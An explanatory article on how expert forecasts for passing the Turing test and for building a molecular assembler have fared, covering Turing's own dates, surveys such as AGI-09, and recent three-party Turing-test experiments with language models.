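# Expert timelines for passing the Turing test and building a molecular assembler, and how they have fared

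## What do "passing the Turing test" and "molecular assembly" mean?

In the Turing test, a judge communicating only by text tries to tell a machine from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A molecular assembler is a programmable machine that builds structures by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and so far nobody has reported building a general-purpose assembler. Technologists have been predicting dates for both milestones for decades.

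Both terms can refer to more than one milestone, so whether an old forecast came true depends a lot on which one the forecaster meant. A chatbot that fools a third of its judges for five minutes has passed the test on one reading of Turing and clearly failed it on another. Sunscreen with zinc oxide nanoparticles counts as nanotechnology under the usual official definition, though it has nothing to do with assemblers.

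### The imitation game and its pass mark

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead him and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the usual modern version, a judge has to tell a human from a machine pretending to be one. Almost any subject is allowed. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the answer to an addition problem comes after a thirty-second pause and is off by a hundred, so he was clearly not asking for calculating power.

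What score counts as a pass? Scholars disagree, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sets out three rules that people use.

One rule comes from Turing's prediction in the same paper that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, which means the machine would fool the judge at least 30% of the time. In 2014 the organisers of a competition at the University of Reading used this rule to declare a pass after the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, call this a misreading, because Turing was predicting how far programmers would get by a certain date, not setting a pass mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* makes the same distinction and treats the percentage and the time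 limit as adjustable. This seems right, because in 1952 Turing put success in the unrestricted game at least 100 years away, which is hard to reconcile with a pass mark he expected machines to reach by 2000.

A stricter rule is parity between the machine and a human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge talk to a human and a machine at the same time and pick the human. If judges can't tell the two apart, they can only guess, so the machine's win rate (the share of games in which the judge takes it for the human) should be about 50%.

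A machine that fools judges 30% of the time is much easier to detect than one that fools them 50% of the time. At 30%, judges are right more than twice as often as they are wrong. If eleven such judges voted independently, the majority would catch the machine about 92% of the time, whereas at 50% a majority vote would be no more accurate than a single judge.

The remaining rule uses Turing's own comparison, in which the machine passes if judges do no better against it than they do in the man/woman game. Temtsin and colleagues ran the man/woman game, and 16 of 37 interrogators (43%) identified the man. This doesn't differ significantly from chance, and they suggest later experimenters could skip the man/woman game and use 50% instead. With only 37 games, the estimate is imprecise (a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 29% to 59%), but it gives no reason to think Turing's comparison would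 set a much lower bar than parity.

Parity is hard to establish because an experimenter has to show the absence of a difference, and small experiments easily miss differences. If a machine wins 7 games out of 20, its win rate is 35%, but pure guessing would produce a result that low or lower about 13% of the time, so the usual tests would not distinguish the machine from a human. If it wins 70 out of 200, the win rate is the same but the machine has clearly failed. A result "not significantly below 50%" is therefore weak evidence without the number of games. A win rate significantly above 50% is much stronger evidence, although parity doesn't require it.

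Passing under any of these rules would not settle whether a machine can think. According to the Open Encyclopedia, Turing treated passing as sufficient but not necessary for thinking, whereas Jones and Bergen regard the test as a measure of humanlikeness. The forecasts are mostly about the narrower question of whether judges can tell a machine from a human.

### What makes a test easy or hard

How to interpret a score depends most on the number of parties in the test. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is a human or a machine. A score of 50% is not a meaningful threshold in this format, because a trusting judge could call every witness human. In a two-party experiment that Jones and Bergen ran in 2024, judges took the language model GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, but they correctly identified actual humans 67% of the time, according to Temtsin and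 colleagues' summary of the experiment.

In a three-party test, the judge questions a human and a machine side by side, so a judge who guesses at random is right 50% of the time. Jones and Bergen give two reasons to expect this to be harder for the machine than a test with a single witness: the judge can compare it directly with a real person instead of a mental picture of one, and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. In a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), Turing described a version in which a jury questions one hidden player at a time, and he worried that jurors might say "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled.

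Turing tests customarily last five minutes, but that figure appears only in Turing's prediction. Jones and Bergen read it as his suggested duration, while according to the Open Encyclopedia he set none. Five minutes allows little typed conversation, and the median game in Jones and Bergen's experiment had eight messages. They later added a replication with 15-minute games, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. When Temtsin and colleagues let judges take as long as they liked, games against a machine lasted 14 minutes on average, and only 4 of the 74 games overall ended within five minutes.

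More time may favour the judge. Temtsin and colleagues found that duration had no effect on accuracy, but their experiment could hardly have detected one, because the judges caught the machine in 36 of 37 games, leaving almost no errors to explain, and each judge chose when to stop. The long adversarial test lasts hours and uses informed judges who try to expose the machine. The best-known example is the bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Under the rules Kurzweil set out in *A wager on the Turing test*, three judges interview each candidate for two hours.

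Turing would probably not have picked expert judges. In 1952 he said that judges "should not be expert" about machines, so Temtsin and colleagues kept people from computer science and philosophy out of their machine games. Jones and Bergen used undergraduates and paid online participants. Their knowledge of language models had no consistent relation to accuracy, but technique did seem to matter. The judges who did best made strange remarks to see the reaction, or tried "jailbreaks", commands meant to override a model's instructions. Someone who has practised these tricks should be harder to fool than an average person. A long test with expert judges is therefore considerably harder to pass than the game Turing described, and success in the short game doesn't settle forecasts about the long one.

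### From nanoscale materials to the nanofactory

Claims about building with atoms form a ladder, and the rungs are far apart.

1. Nanoscale materials have features a few billionths of a metre across. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, describe metal clusters in which chemists fix the exact number of atoms by controlling reaction time and temperature. They also describe DNA origami, in which a long DNA strand folds into a designed shape because its bases pair up. These products can be atomically precise, but no machine puts the parts in place.
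2. Moving single atoms takes a scanning probe microscope, an instrument with a very sharp tip that can image atoms and sometimes shift them. IBM researchers used one in 1989 to write the company's initials in xenon atoms on a metal surface.
3. Mechanosynthesis means making chemical bonds by mechanically holding and moving the reacting molecules. The tip carries a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and a bond forms there and not elsewhere. At this level a skilled operator builds a small structure, slowly.
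4. A molecular assembler does this under program control, over and over, and can switch to a different product with a change of instructions.
5. A nanofactory is a proposed desktop-scale system in which many nanoscale machines together build products large enough to hold.

Going from mechanosynthesis to an assembler mainly requires repetition and reliability. The organisers of a 2015 workshop at the US Department of Energy listed what such a system has to do: bring individual feedstock molecules to the workspace, prepare them if necessary, move each to a specified atomic position, bind it there, and repeat until the product is finished without defects. The last requirement is hard to meet. *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks* (Drexler, 2015) gives an example target of roughly one misplaced block in a million. At that error rate, a product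 of a million blocks would be flawless only about 37% of the time.

Drexler's own proposal for that workshop also shows that the definition of "assembler" is unclear. His machine, 50 to 100 nanometres across, would move a catalytic tool over a growing workpiece and activate chosen sites. Building blocks about a nanometre wide would then drift in through the surrounding liquid and bind at those sites. Later generations would have finer control and use smaller blocks. The machine is programmable and its products are atomically precise, but it positions the reaction site rather than the reacting molecule, and each block contains many atoms. Anyone betting on "an assembler by 2040" would want to agree in advance whether such a machine counts. Popular accounts often include self-replication, but that is a separate requirement, because a machine could build to order without being able to copy itself.

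What is ordinarily called "nanotechnology" today covers the bottom of this ladder. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme that began around 2000, defines the field as work on matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres in size. This includes coatings, catalysts, drug carriers and computer chips. It also includes single-atom manipulation, but almost nothing in the industry depends on that. In *Engines of Creation*, nanotechnology meant assemblers and what they would make. A prediction from around 1990 that nanotechnology would be a large industry by 2010 is therefore correct in the later sense of the word but wrong in the earlier one.

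Drexler and others now tend to use "atomically precise manufacturing", or APM, to mean making products with nanoscale machinery that puts every atom in a specified place. Its meaning has also started to shift. Shvydun and colleagues apply the term to DNA origami, metal clusters and patterned silicon surfaces, and complain that earlier writers on APM considered only a speculative extreme. The complaint is partly fair as a plea for attention to present work, but APM in their sense already exists, while the kind that the assembler forecasts are about does not. Drexler distinguishes self-assembly, in which the design has to be encoded in complex components, from positional control, which is supposed to remove that constraint.

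### How to read a forecast

The oldest forecasts are single dates, such as Turing's "about fifty years". A single date doesn't show whether the forecaster thought the event would probably happen by then, almost certainly would, or only could. Respondents to later surveys often give three dates instead, by which they think the event has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. The 50% date is the respondent's median forecast, though "median forecast" can also mean the middle answer of a group. Someone who answers 2030, 2045 and 2100 has a median of 2045 but would not be very surprised if the event happened in 2032, and if it still hadn't happened by 2046, that would be only weak evidence against their forecast.

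Other forecasts give the probability that an event will happen by a fixed date. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked about the Kurzweil–Kapor bet on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions. In late October 2025 the pooled probability was 85%. A related question asked when an AI would first pass "a long, informed, adversarial Turing test", and its median was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. That median implies a probability not far above one half by the end of 2029, compared with 85% for the first question. Different groups of forecasters may explain part of the gap. But the questions also have different resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether an event has happened, so forecasters who read them carefully are predicting two different things.

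Conditional forecasts cause the most misreading. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that an assembler will exist by 2100, with a median date of 2060 if it does. The forecast will be reported as "2060", but the chance it gives to an assembler by 2060 is half of 60%, or 30%. The condition can also be another technology. A forecaster might give assemblers by 2050 a 60% chance if AI can do most engineering by 2035 and 5% if it can't. If those two cases are equally likely, the overall chance is 32.5%, and nearly all of it comes from the case where AI can do most engineering.

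That second kind of condition largely explains why people forecast the two milestones together. Often the same people were interested in both. *Engines of Creation* has a chapter on thinking machines, and Kurzweil has published dates for machine intelligence and for nanotechnology. They also had a similar argument for each. Brains show that matter can converse, and cells show that it can build with molecular precision, so both milestones looked like engineering problems with an uncertain date. Each technology was also expected to help the other. Shvydun and colleagues still argue that AI can help simulate and design atomically precise systems, and that atomically precise manufacturing can supply smaller transistors for AI. A forecaster who expects AI to design the assembler has made a conditional forecast, even if they published only a pair of dates.

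## When did experts expect a machine to pass the Turing test?

Before large language models, published forecasts of when a machine would pass the Turing test ranged from about 2000 to the second half of this century. Most were based on very little calculation, and the forecasters didn't all mean the same test.

### Turing's fifty years

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years programmers would be able to write a program that fooled an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. He expected the computer to need about 10^9 binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes, which was roughly 6,000 times the 165,000 or so that the Manchester computer of the time held. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would talk about machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

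Turing based the storage figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the low end, guessed that most of this capacity holds visual impressions, and concluded that 10^9 would probably be enough for the game, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at twice that. He thought engineers could already build a store of 10^7 digits, a hundredth of that requirement. He was even less worried about speed, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

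The remaining task was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, if nothing they wrote went to waste. The arithmetic is correct (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 × 10^9), but the fifty years is an input to the calculation. With six hundred programmers, the same calculation would give five years. He offered no other derivation of the date.

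Turing proposed instead to write a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would contain little mechanism, and then educate it. The first version would probably learn badly, so the experimenter would try others and keep the better ones. This resembles evolution, but Turing expected it to be faster because a person can trace a weakness to its cause and think of a suitable change. Rewards and punishments alone would carry too little information, so the teacher would also need to give orders in some symbolic language. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. His forecast therefore depended on a way of training machines that had barely been developed.

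Turing wrote that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and that the only satisfactory evidence would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment. He spent much of the paper answering objections. His reply to people who say a machine will never do some particular thing is the most relevant to dates. He thought they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which had very little storage and did one job each. He pointed out that until recently even a thousand digits of storage had been very rare. That is a good answer to "never", but it gives no reason to expect a machine to pass by 2000 rather than by 2050 or 2100.

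### "At least 100 years"

According to Gonçalves's doctoral thesis on the imitation game, *Machines will think* (2020), Turing repeated his date in a BBC talk in May 1951. He said a suitable program would probably be possible at the end of the century. He also agreed that nobody yet knew how to program a computer to behave like a brain, which he considered the wisest criticism of describing computers as brains.

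Eight months later Turing gave a much longer estimate. In the BBC discussion of January 1952, the mathematician Max Newman said it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred". Turing agreed, and said it would take "at least 100 years". All four speakers were reading prepared comments, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, so he probably chose the figure deliberately.

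Gonçalves thinks Turing had changed his mind, and describes the 1952 answer as a postponement. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, instead calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around the turn of the century. If she is right, the two dates presumably refer to different tests. Turing would have expected a machine to fool 30% of average interrogators for five minutes by about 2000, but he would not have expected one to hold up against someone like Newman asking whatever he liked before 2052.

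Proudfoot's reading is attractive because it doesn't require Turing to have abandoned a date he had repeated only eight months earlier. But interrogators in the 1950 game could already ask almost anything, and standing "any chance" sounds like a lower bar than fooling 30% of judges. Turing may also have become more concerned about speed. When Newman objected in 1952 that a program analysing every possible game of chess would run for thousands of millions of years, Turing replied that this "time factor" would involve "all the real technical difficulty". This is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because Newman's example was an exhaustive search, which is not how Turing hoped to win the imitation game. It seems slightly more likely that the two dates answer different questions, but a fair statement of Turing's view should include both.

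Geoffrey Jefferson, the neurosurgeon on the panel, said that people had claimed since the time of Descartes that an artificial man was only a few years away, "perhaps 3 or 4 or maybe 50". He gave no date of his own. In Gonçalves's account, Jefferson mainly doubted that a machine without a body's chemistry and emotions could think. He couldn't see how a machine could announce that it disliked a program it had been given. Newman answered that if he wrote a routine to print those words, Jefferson would call it a childish trick. Jefferson replied that he wanted the machine to reject the problem because it found the problem offensive. This exchange makes it hard to count Jefferson as a sceptic about the Turing test specifically, since he could have watched a machine fool every judge and still denied that it was thinking.

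### The BT timeline: 2006–2010

The most aggressive forecast is in *2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild and Pearson, 2005), a list of several hundred predictions from the British telecommunications company BT. It gives the date 2006–2010 for "AI chatbots indistinguishable from people by 95 % of population".

Taken literally, this is a much higher bar than Turing's. Suppose 95% of judges can't tell the chatbot from a person and have to guess, while the other 5% are always right. In a three-party test, the machine would then win 47.5% of the time. An experimenter would need well over a thousand games to distinguish that reliably from 50%. Under the entry's timeline, programmers therefore had at most five years to get from the chatbots of 2005 to something very close to a full pass.

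Neild and Pearson gave no argument for the date. They compiled the list from the previous edition, the web, magazines, newsletters and "chats with world experts", and offered it as a way to start workshops where people could argue whether each date was too early or too late. They wrote that they were "just saying they are possible", so an entry is not a median forecast and doesn't show how likely the editors or their experts thought the event was. It's reasonable to count the entry as a miss, but it is weak evidence of what AI researchers believed in 2005.

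The neighbouring entries are more informative because they show what the editors thought a convincing chatbot would require. The list has an AI passing GCSEs (the exams English pupils take at about 16) in 2008–2012, gaining a degree in 2013–2017, and earning a PhD and a Nobel Prize in the 2020s. It puts technology "imitating thinking processes of the brain" in 2013–2017. The list therefore has a machine passing for human in conversation before it can pass a school exam. The editors evidently considered conversation one of the easier human abilities to copy, but most people who worked on general AI did not.

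### The AGI-09 survey: 2040

In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington, DC on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like competence. They described the survey for a general audience in Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, and in a journal article, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*. They asked when AI would reach four milestones:

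- passing the Turing test, which they described as "carrying on a conversation well enough to pass as a human"
- matching a third-grade pupil (a child of about eight) at solving problems
- doing Nobel-quality science
- going beyond human level to superhuman intelligence

The median dates for a machine to pass the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance, according to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts. Respondents gave a "best estimate" and dates for a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance. AI Impacts treats the best estimate as the 50% date, though at least one of the 21 respondents seems to have meant something else by it.

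A respondent with these median dates would have thought it unlikely but possible that a machine would pass within eleven years, and would have given a 10% chance that none would pass within 66 years. The spread matters more than the 2040 date, because a range that wide suggests the experts had little idea when a machine would pass.

Some respondents asked which Turing test was meant, and the organisers told them to think of a one-hour version, because chatbots might find ways to game a five-minute one. An hour is half the length of the interviews in Kurzweil's bet, for which he gave 2029, and twelve times Turing's five minutes. Respondents who didn't ask may have pictured something else, so the survey contains no clear forecast for the five-minute test. The organisers' advice suggests that they expected that test to be passed earlier and for less interesting reasons.

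Other questions in the survey probably made passing the test seem an even bigger milestone. The organisers asked how likely a negative outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI able to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four respondents put the chance above 60% in all three cases. People don't usually worry that much about a program that can only hold a convincing conversation, so at least some respondents were presumably thinking of a machine with general intelligence that could also pass the test.

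Respondents agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, but disagreed about the order of the rest. Goertzel and colleagues quote two who thought the Turing test was harder than Nobel-quality science, because a machine that could do the science would still have to hide its superior abilities and fake human irrationality and emotion. Another thought a machine might pass the third-grade exam first, through "advances in natural language processing", without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

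The last argument also applies to the Turing test. If better language processing can get a machine through an exam without the intelligence the exam is supposed to measure, it might also get a machine through a conversation. The argument that imitation is especially hard assumes that engineers would build a powerful mind first and then teach it to act human. A system built from the start to reproduce human conversation would pick up the irrationality and emotional language too. Turing partly anticipated this in 1950, when he suggested that a machine taught through learning would acquire human fallibility without special coaching.

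Respondents' estimates moved by only a few years when the organisers asked them to suppose that AGI research received $100 billion a year. Because of a typo, some respondents read $1 billion instead, but this shouldn't change the conclusion much, since respondents' comments also suggest that extra funding would make little difference. Many thought progress needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable people. Others expected funders to back the wrong approach, and cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large government computing programme, as an example. Several thought that so much money would slow the field down by turning researchers into administrators. Goertzel and colleagues believed these answers were sincere because the respondents would themselves have benefited from the funding.

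### Who was missing from the AGI-09 sample

The sample of 21 people was small and unusual. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students. Six more led research at information technology or independent AI organisations, and two were researchers at large corporations. The other two were a non-profit administrator and a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

The organisers didn't sample AI researchers who stayed away from AGI conferences, who made up most of the field in 2009. Baum and colleagues wrote that human-level AI occupied only a fraction of AI research. AI Impacts considers the respondents expert but probably selected for optimism, since people who think AGI is far off have less reason to work on it or travel to a conference about it. Even the most pessimistic respondent gave at least a 10% chance that AI would reach some of the milestones within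 a few decades. Some people in a broader group of AI researchers would surely have given a lower chance.

### Surveys about human-level AI

Researchers had surveyed broader groups for decades, but about human-level AI rather than the Turing test. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists the exact wording of each question, and AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* gives more detail on one of the surveys.

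| Survey | Who answered | What they had to date | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists working in or near AI | a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" | under a third by 1992, nearly a third by 2022, the rest later |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 technology experts, few of them in AI | the knowledge and computing power to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" | median 2085 |
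| AI@50, 2006 | academics at an AI conference | computers able "to simulate every aspect of human intelligence" | 41% more than 50 years, 41% never |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 people online | AI surpassing human-level intelligence | median between 2030 and 2050 |

The 1972 survey, by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, conflicts with the common belief that early AI researchers were wildly optimistic, as AI Impacts points out. The median answer was 50 years, which is further off than the 31 years the AGI-09 group gave for the Turing test. Respondents seem to have chosen between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, so the median is only approximate, but more than a third of them chose the longest option.

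William Bainbridge's respondents had contributed to reports on how nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science might converge. Their median of 2085 is 45 years later than the AGI-09 median. Part of the gap may come from optimism among AGI researchers, and part from Bainbridge's respondents knowing less about the subject, since most worked in other fields. The wording could also explain a lot of the gap, because a machine functionally equivalent to the brain has to do everything a brain does, including running a body, which is more than a machine needs to chat by text.

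AI Impacts also lists a much more sceptical estimate from the economist Robin Hanson, who used a different method. He informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. Around half answered between 5% and 10%. At 10% every 20 years, the whole distance takes 200 years. Experts know more about the past than about the future, which is an advantage of this method, but the extrapolation assumes steady progress, and nobody can measure "10% of the way to human level".

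A machine could talk well enough to pass the Turing test but fall short of human-level AI because it couldn't run a laboratory or learn a trade. It could also do better science than any human and still fail the test within a minute, as the two AGI-09 respondents expected. AI Impacts nevertheless includes the AGI-09 dates for the Turing test in its table of human-level AI forecasts, with a note that respondents may not have shared a definition. Across seven surveys from around 2010, the median 50% dates for human-level AI or something similar fell between 2035 and 2050, and the AGI-09 date of 2040 for the Turing test is well inside that range. This is some evidence that the AGI-09 respondents were in effect predicting when human-level AI would arrive, although a sample of 21 could produce such a date by coincidence.

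The difference matters most for the people who answered "never". At AI@50, a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 82% of respondents said either "never" or "more than 50 years", the most sceptical result of the surveys in the table. Goertzel and colleagues describe the respondents as a handpicked group of academic AI researchers who mostly didn't work on AGI. But the question was about simulating *every* aspect of human intelligence, so someone who expected a chatbot to fool most judges within ten years still had to answer "never" if they thought computers would never master, say, artistic judgement.

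## Has an AI system passed the Turing test?

An AI system has passed the Turing test if the test is a short typed conversation and the judges are ordinary people. In a three-party experiment that Jones and Bergen first reported in 2025, judges picked OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 over a real person 73% of the time. The model had instructions to play a particular kind of person, and without them judges usually picked the real person. Later experiments mostly support this result, but several are small, and none had experts test a recent model for hours.

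### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

The businessman Hugh Loebner paid for a yearly Turing test, the Loebner Prize, for several decades. The contests stopped after 2019 because Loebner had died and the money had run out, according to Biever (2023), in *The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail*. The most humanlike program won a prize each year, so a program could win without fooling anybody. Most of the entrants relied on hand-written rules and stock replies, and the contests ended just before language models became good at conversation.

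In the 2014 Reading competition, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language, and ten of the thirty judges took it for a human. Most experts rejected the organisers' claim of a pass, partly because it relied on Turing's 30% prediction. The character also excused almost any failure, since judges could blame ignorant or garbled answers on the boy's age or his English. With only thirty judges, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 51%, so it isn't clear that the program could reliably fool 30% of judges.

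Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, therefore count none of the many attempts of the previous 75 years as a success. The complaint about Goostman's character also applies to their result, because GPT-4.5 also did well by playing a young person with limited knowledge. But the scores are very different. Two thirds of the judges recognized Goostman as a machine, even with the excuses its character provided.

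### From one witness to two

The first large tests of language models used the two-party format. In the online game Human or Not, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model playing a character. According to *Who are you?* (2026), players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games but only 60% of games against a bot, so the bots passed for human about 40% of the time.

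GPT-4 did better in Jones and Bergen's own two-party test, scoring 54%, and GPT-4o reached 77%. Both models were playing a persona. But two-party scores have no clear pass mark. Jones and Bergen also note that in earlier three-party tests of older models, judges correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time. So it was far from clear that a model with a good two-party score would also fool judges who could compare it directly with a person.

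### The three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, then repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw both conversations side by side in what looked like an ordinary messaging app. The judge sent the first message in each, and nobody could send two messages in a row. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so an instant answer wouldn't give it away. After at most five minutes, the judge said which witness they thought was human, how confident they were, and why.

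The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check that judges could recognise a weak opponent. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each took the test with two prompts, the written instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. The persona prompt described a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The other prompt only told the model to convince the judge that it was human.

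Even the models without a persona got some help from their prompt, which included the instructions given to the human participants, details of the game's interface, and news from after the model's training data ended. In the student version, the prompt also listed the psychology courses on offer that term, in case a judge asked about them.

Jones and Bergen preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. This matters because they had already tried five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and kept the combinations that worked best. Luck would have inflated the best scores from that study, but testing those combinations on new participants removes this problem. The results still describe the best combination they could find, not how a typical chatbot would perform.

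After exclusions they had 1,023 games, with these win rates:

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

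Under the Reading organisers' rule, four of the six entries would have passed, including both models without a persona. Only the models with a persona came close to parity or exceeded it overall.

### How far is 73% from chance?

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of its 254 games. If every judge had guessed, the expected number of wins would be 127, with a standard deviation of √(254 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 8. The actual total was 58 wins higher, a little over seven standard deviations. Guessing would produce a result at least this high in fewer than one in a trillion experiments. The 95% interval for the win rate is about 67% to 78%.

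This calculation assumes that the games were independent, which is nearly true. Each judge judged GPT-4.5 with the persona at most once, so the 254 verdicts come from 254 different people. Some human witnesses appeared in several of these games, but allowing for that couldn't plausibly remove a gap of seven standard deviations.

LLaMa's 56% is less convincing because it averages two groups with different results. LLaMa won 65% of its games with Prolific workers, clearly better than chance, but only 45% (49 of 108) with undergraduates. That gap is about three standard errors, too large to attribute comfortably to luck. The undergraduate result is consistent with parity, but also with a true win rate as low as 36%. Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. LLaMa met that criterion in both groups, but an experiment as small as the undergraduate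 one can miss a real difference.

The weakness of this criterion is even clearer with the models without a persona. Among Prolific workers, neither scored significantly below chance, so on a loose reading they passed too. But some of those workers were probably guessing. If attentive judges always recognize ELIZA as a machine, its 27% win rate implies that about 55% of the workers' verdicts were guesses. That much guessing would turn a true win rate of 32% into the 42% that GPT-4.5 got. The 55% is probably an overestimate, because people do attribute human qualities to ELIZA, but the undergraduates' much lower figures suggest that these models failed.

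Careless judging can't explain GPT-4.5's 73% in the same way, because guessing pulls every score towards 50%.

A 73% win rate, though, means that judges could distinguish GPT-4.5 from the human witnesses. If they couldn't, it would have won about half its games. They must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, because GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a human better than the humans did. A judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. Judges with a more accurate idea of a human might catch GPT-4.5 much more often, although a new prompt could make it harder to catch again.

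### Fifteen minutes

To see whether more time would help the judges, Jones and Bergen preregistered a replication in which every game ran for 15 minutes. The 205 participants, recruited through Prolific, completed 396 games. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as in the shorter games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the replication used the newer GPT-5 instead.

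Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56% with the persona prompt, while ELIZA won 17%. If each of the three played about a third of the games, the 95% intervals are roughly 51% to 67% for GPT-5 and 48% to 64% for LLaMa. On that assumption, GPT-5 was probably a little above parity and LLaMa was near it.

GPT-5's 59% win rate is well below the 76% GPT-4.5 achieved with Prolific workers, but the model and the time limit both changed, so the drop can't be attributed to either. LLaMa is a better guide because it played both versions with the persona. Its win rate among Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Neither drop is statistically clear on its own, but both are in the direction one would expect if extra time helps judges. Within the five-minute version, judges were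 also more accurate in longer games against LLaMa, though not against ELIZA. A modest benefit from extra time seems likely, unless the two groups of workers differed in some other way that explains the drops.

### Replications and contrary results

The most useful independent test took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, preregistered a prediction that a language model would fail it. There is much less Finnish than English text to train on, everyday Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish, and many Finns use AI. In earlier imitation games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

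The model was GPT-5.2, the newest in any of the experiments described here. Each of the 36 participants sent questions to another participant and to the model, and saw both answers at the same time. Of these participants, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 mistook the model for the human, and 3 were so unsure that Segersven and Henttonen counted them as undecided. Guessing would produce almost the same result, so the prediction failed.

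The experiment is small enough that if judges could pick the human 65% of the time, it would fail to detect this more often than not. The software also told GPT-5.2 how long the human's answer was so that it could match the length. This removed a clue that has little to do with cultural knowledge, but a machine in an ordinary conversation wouldn't have that information. I therefore consider the result good evidence that the earlier finding isn't peculiar to Americans writing English, but weak evidence of exact parity.

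*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger project, with 1,916 human judges and 72,191 tests. In most tests, the judge read a finished answer or conversation and couldn't ask questions. Judges labelled machine conversation as machine-made 47% of the time. In a smaller live test, judges questioned a human and a machine together. They caught GPT-3.5-Turbo every time, but did not always catch Meta's LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled.

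The clearest contrary result is still from Temtsin and colleagues, whose judges had no time limit and correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, an older model than GPT-4.5, in 36 of 37 games. GPT-4o without a persona won only 21% of its five-minute games in Jones and Bergen's study, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to, but 1 win in 37 is still significantly worse than 21%. The extra time probably helped the judges, and differences in the prompt or in how hard the judges tried may also have contributed.

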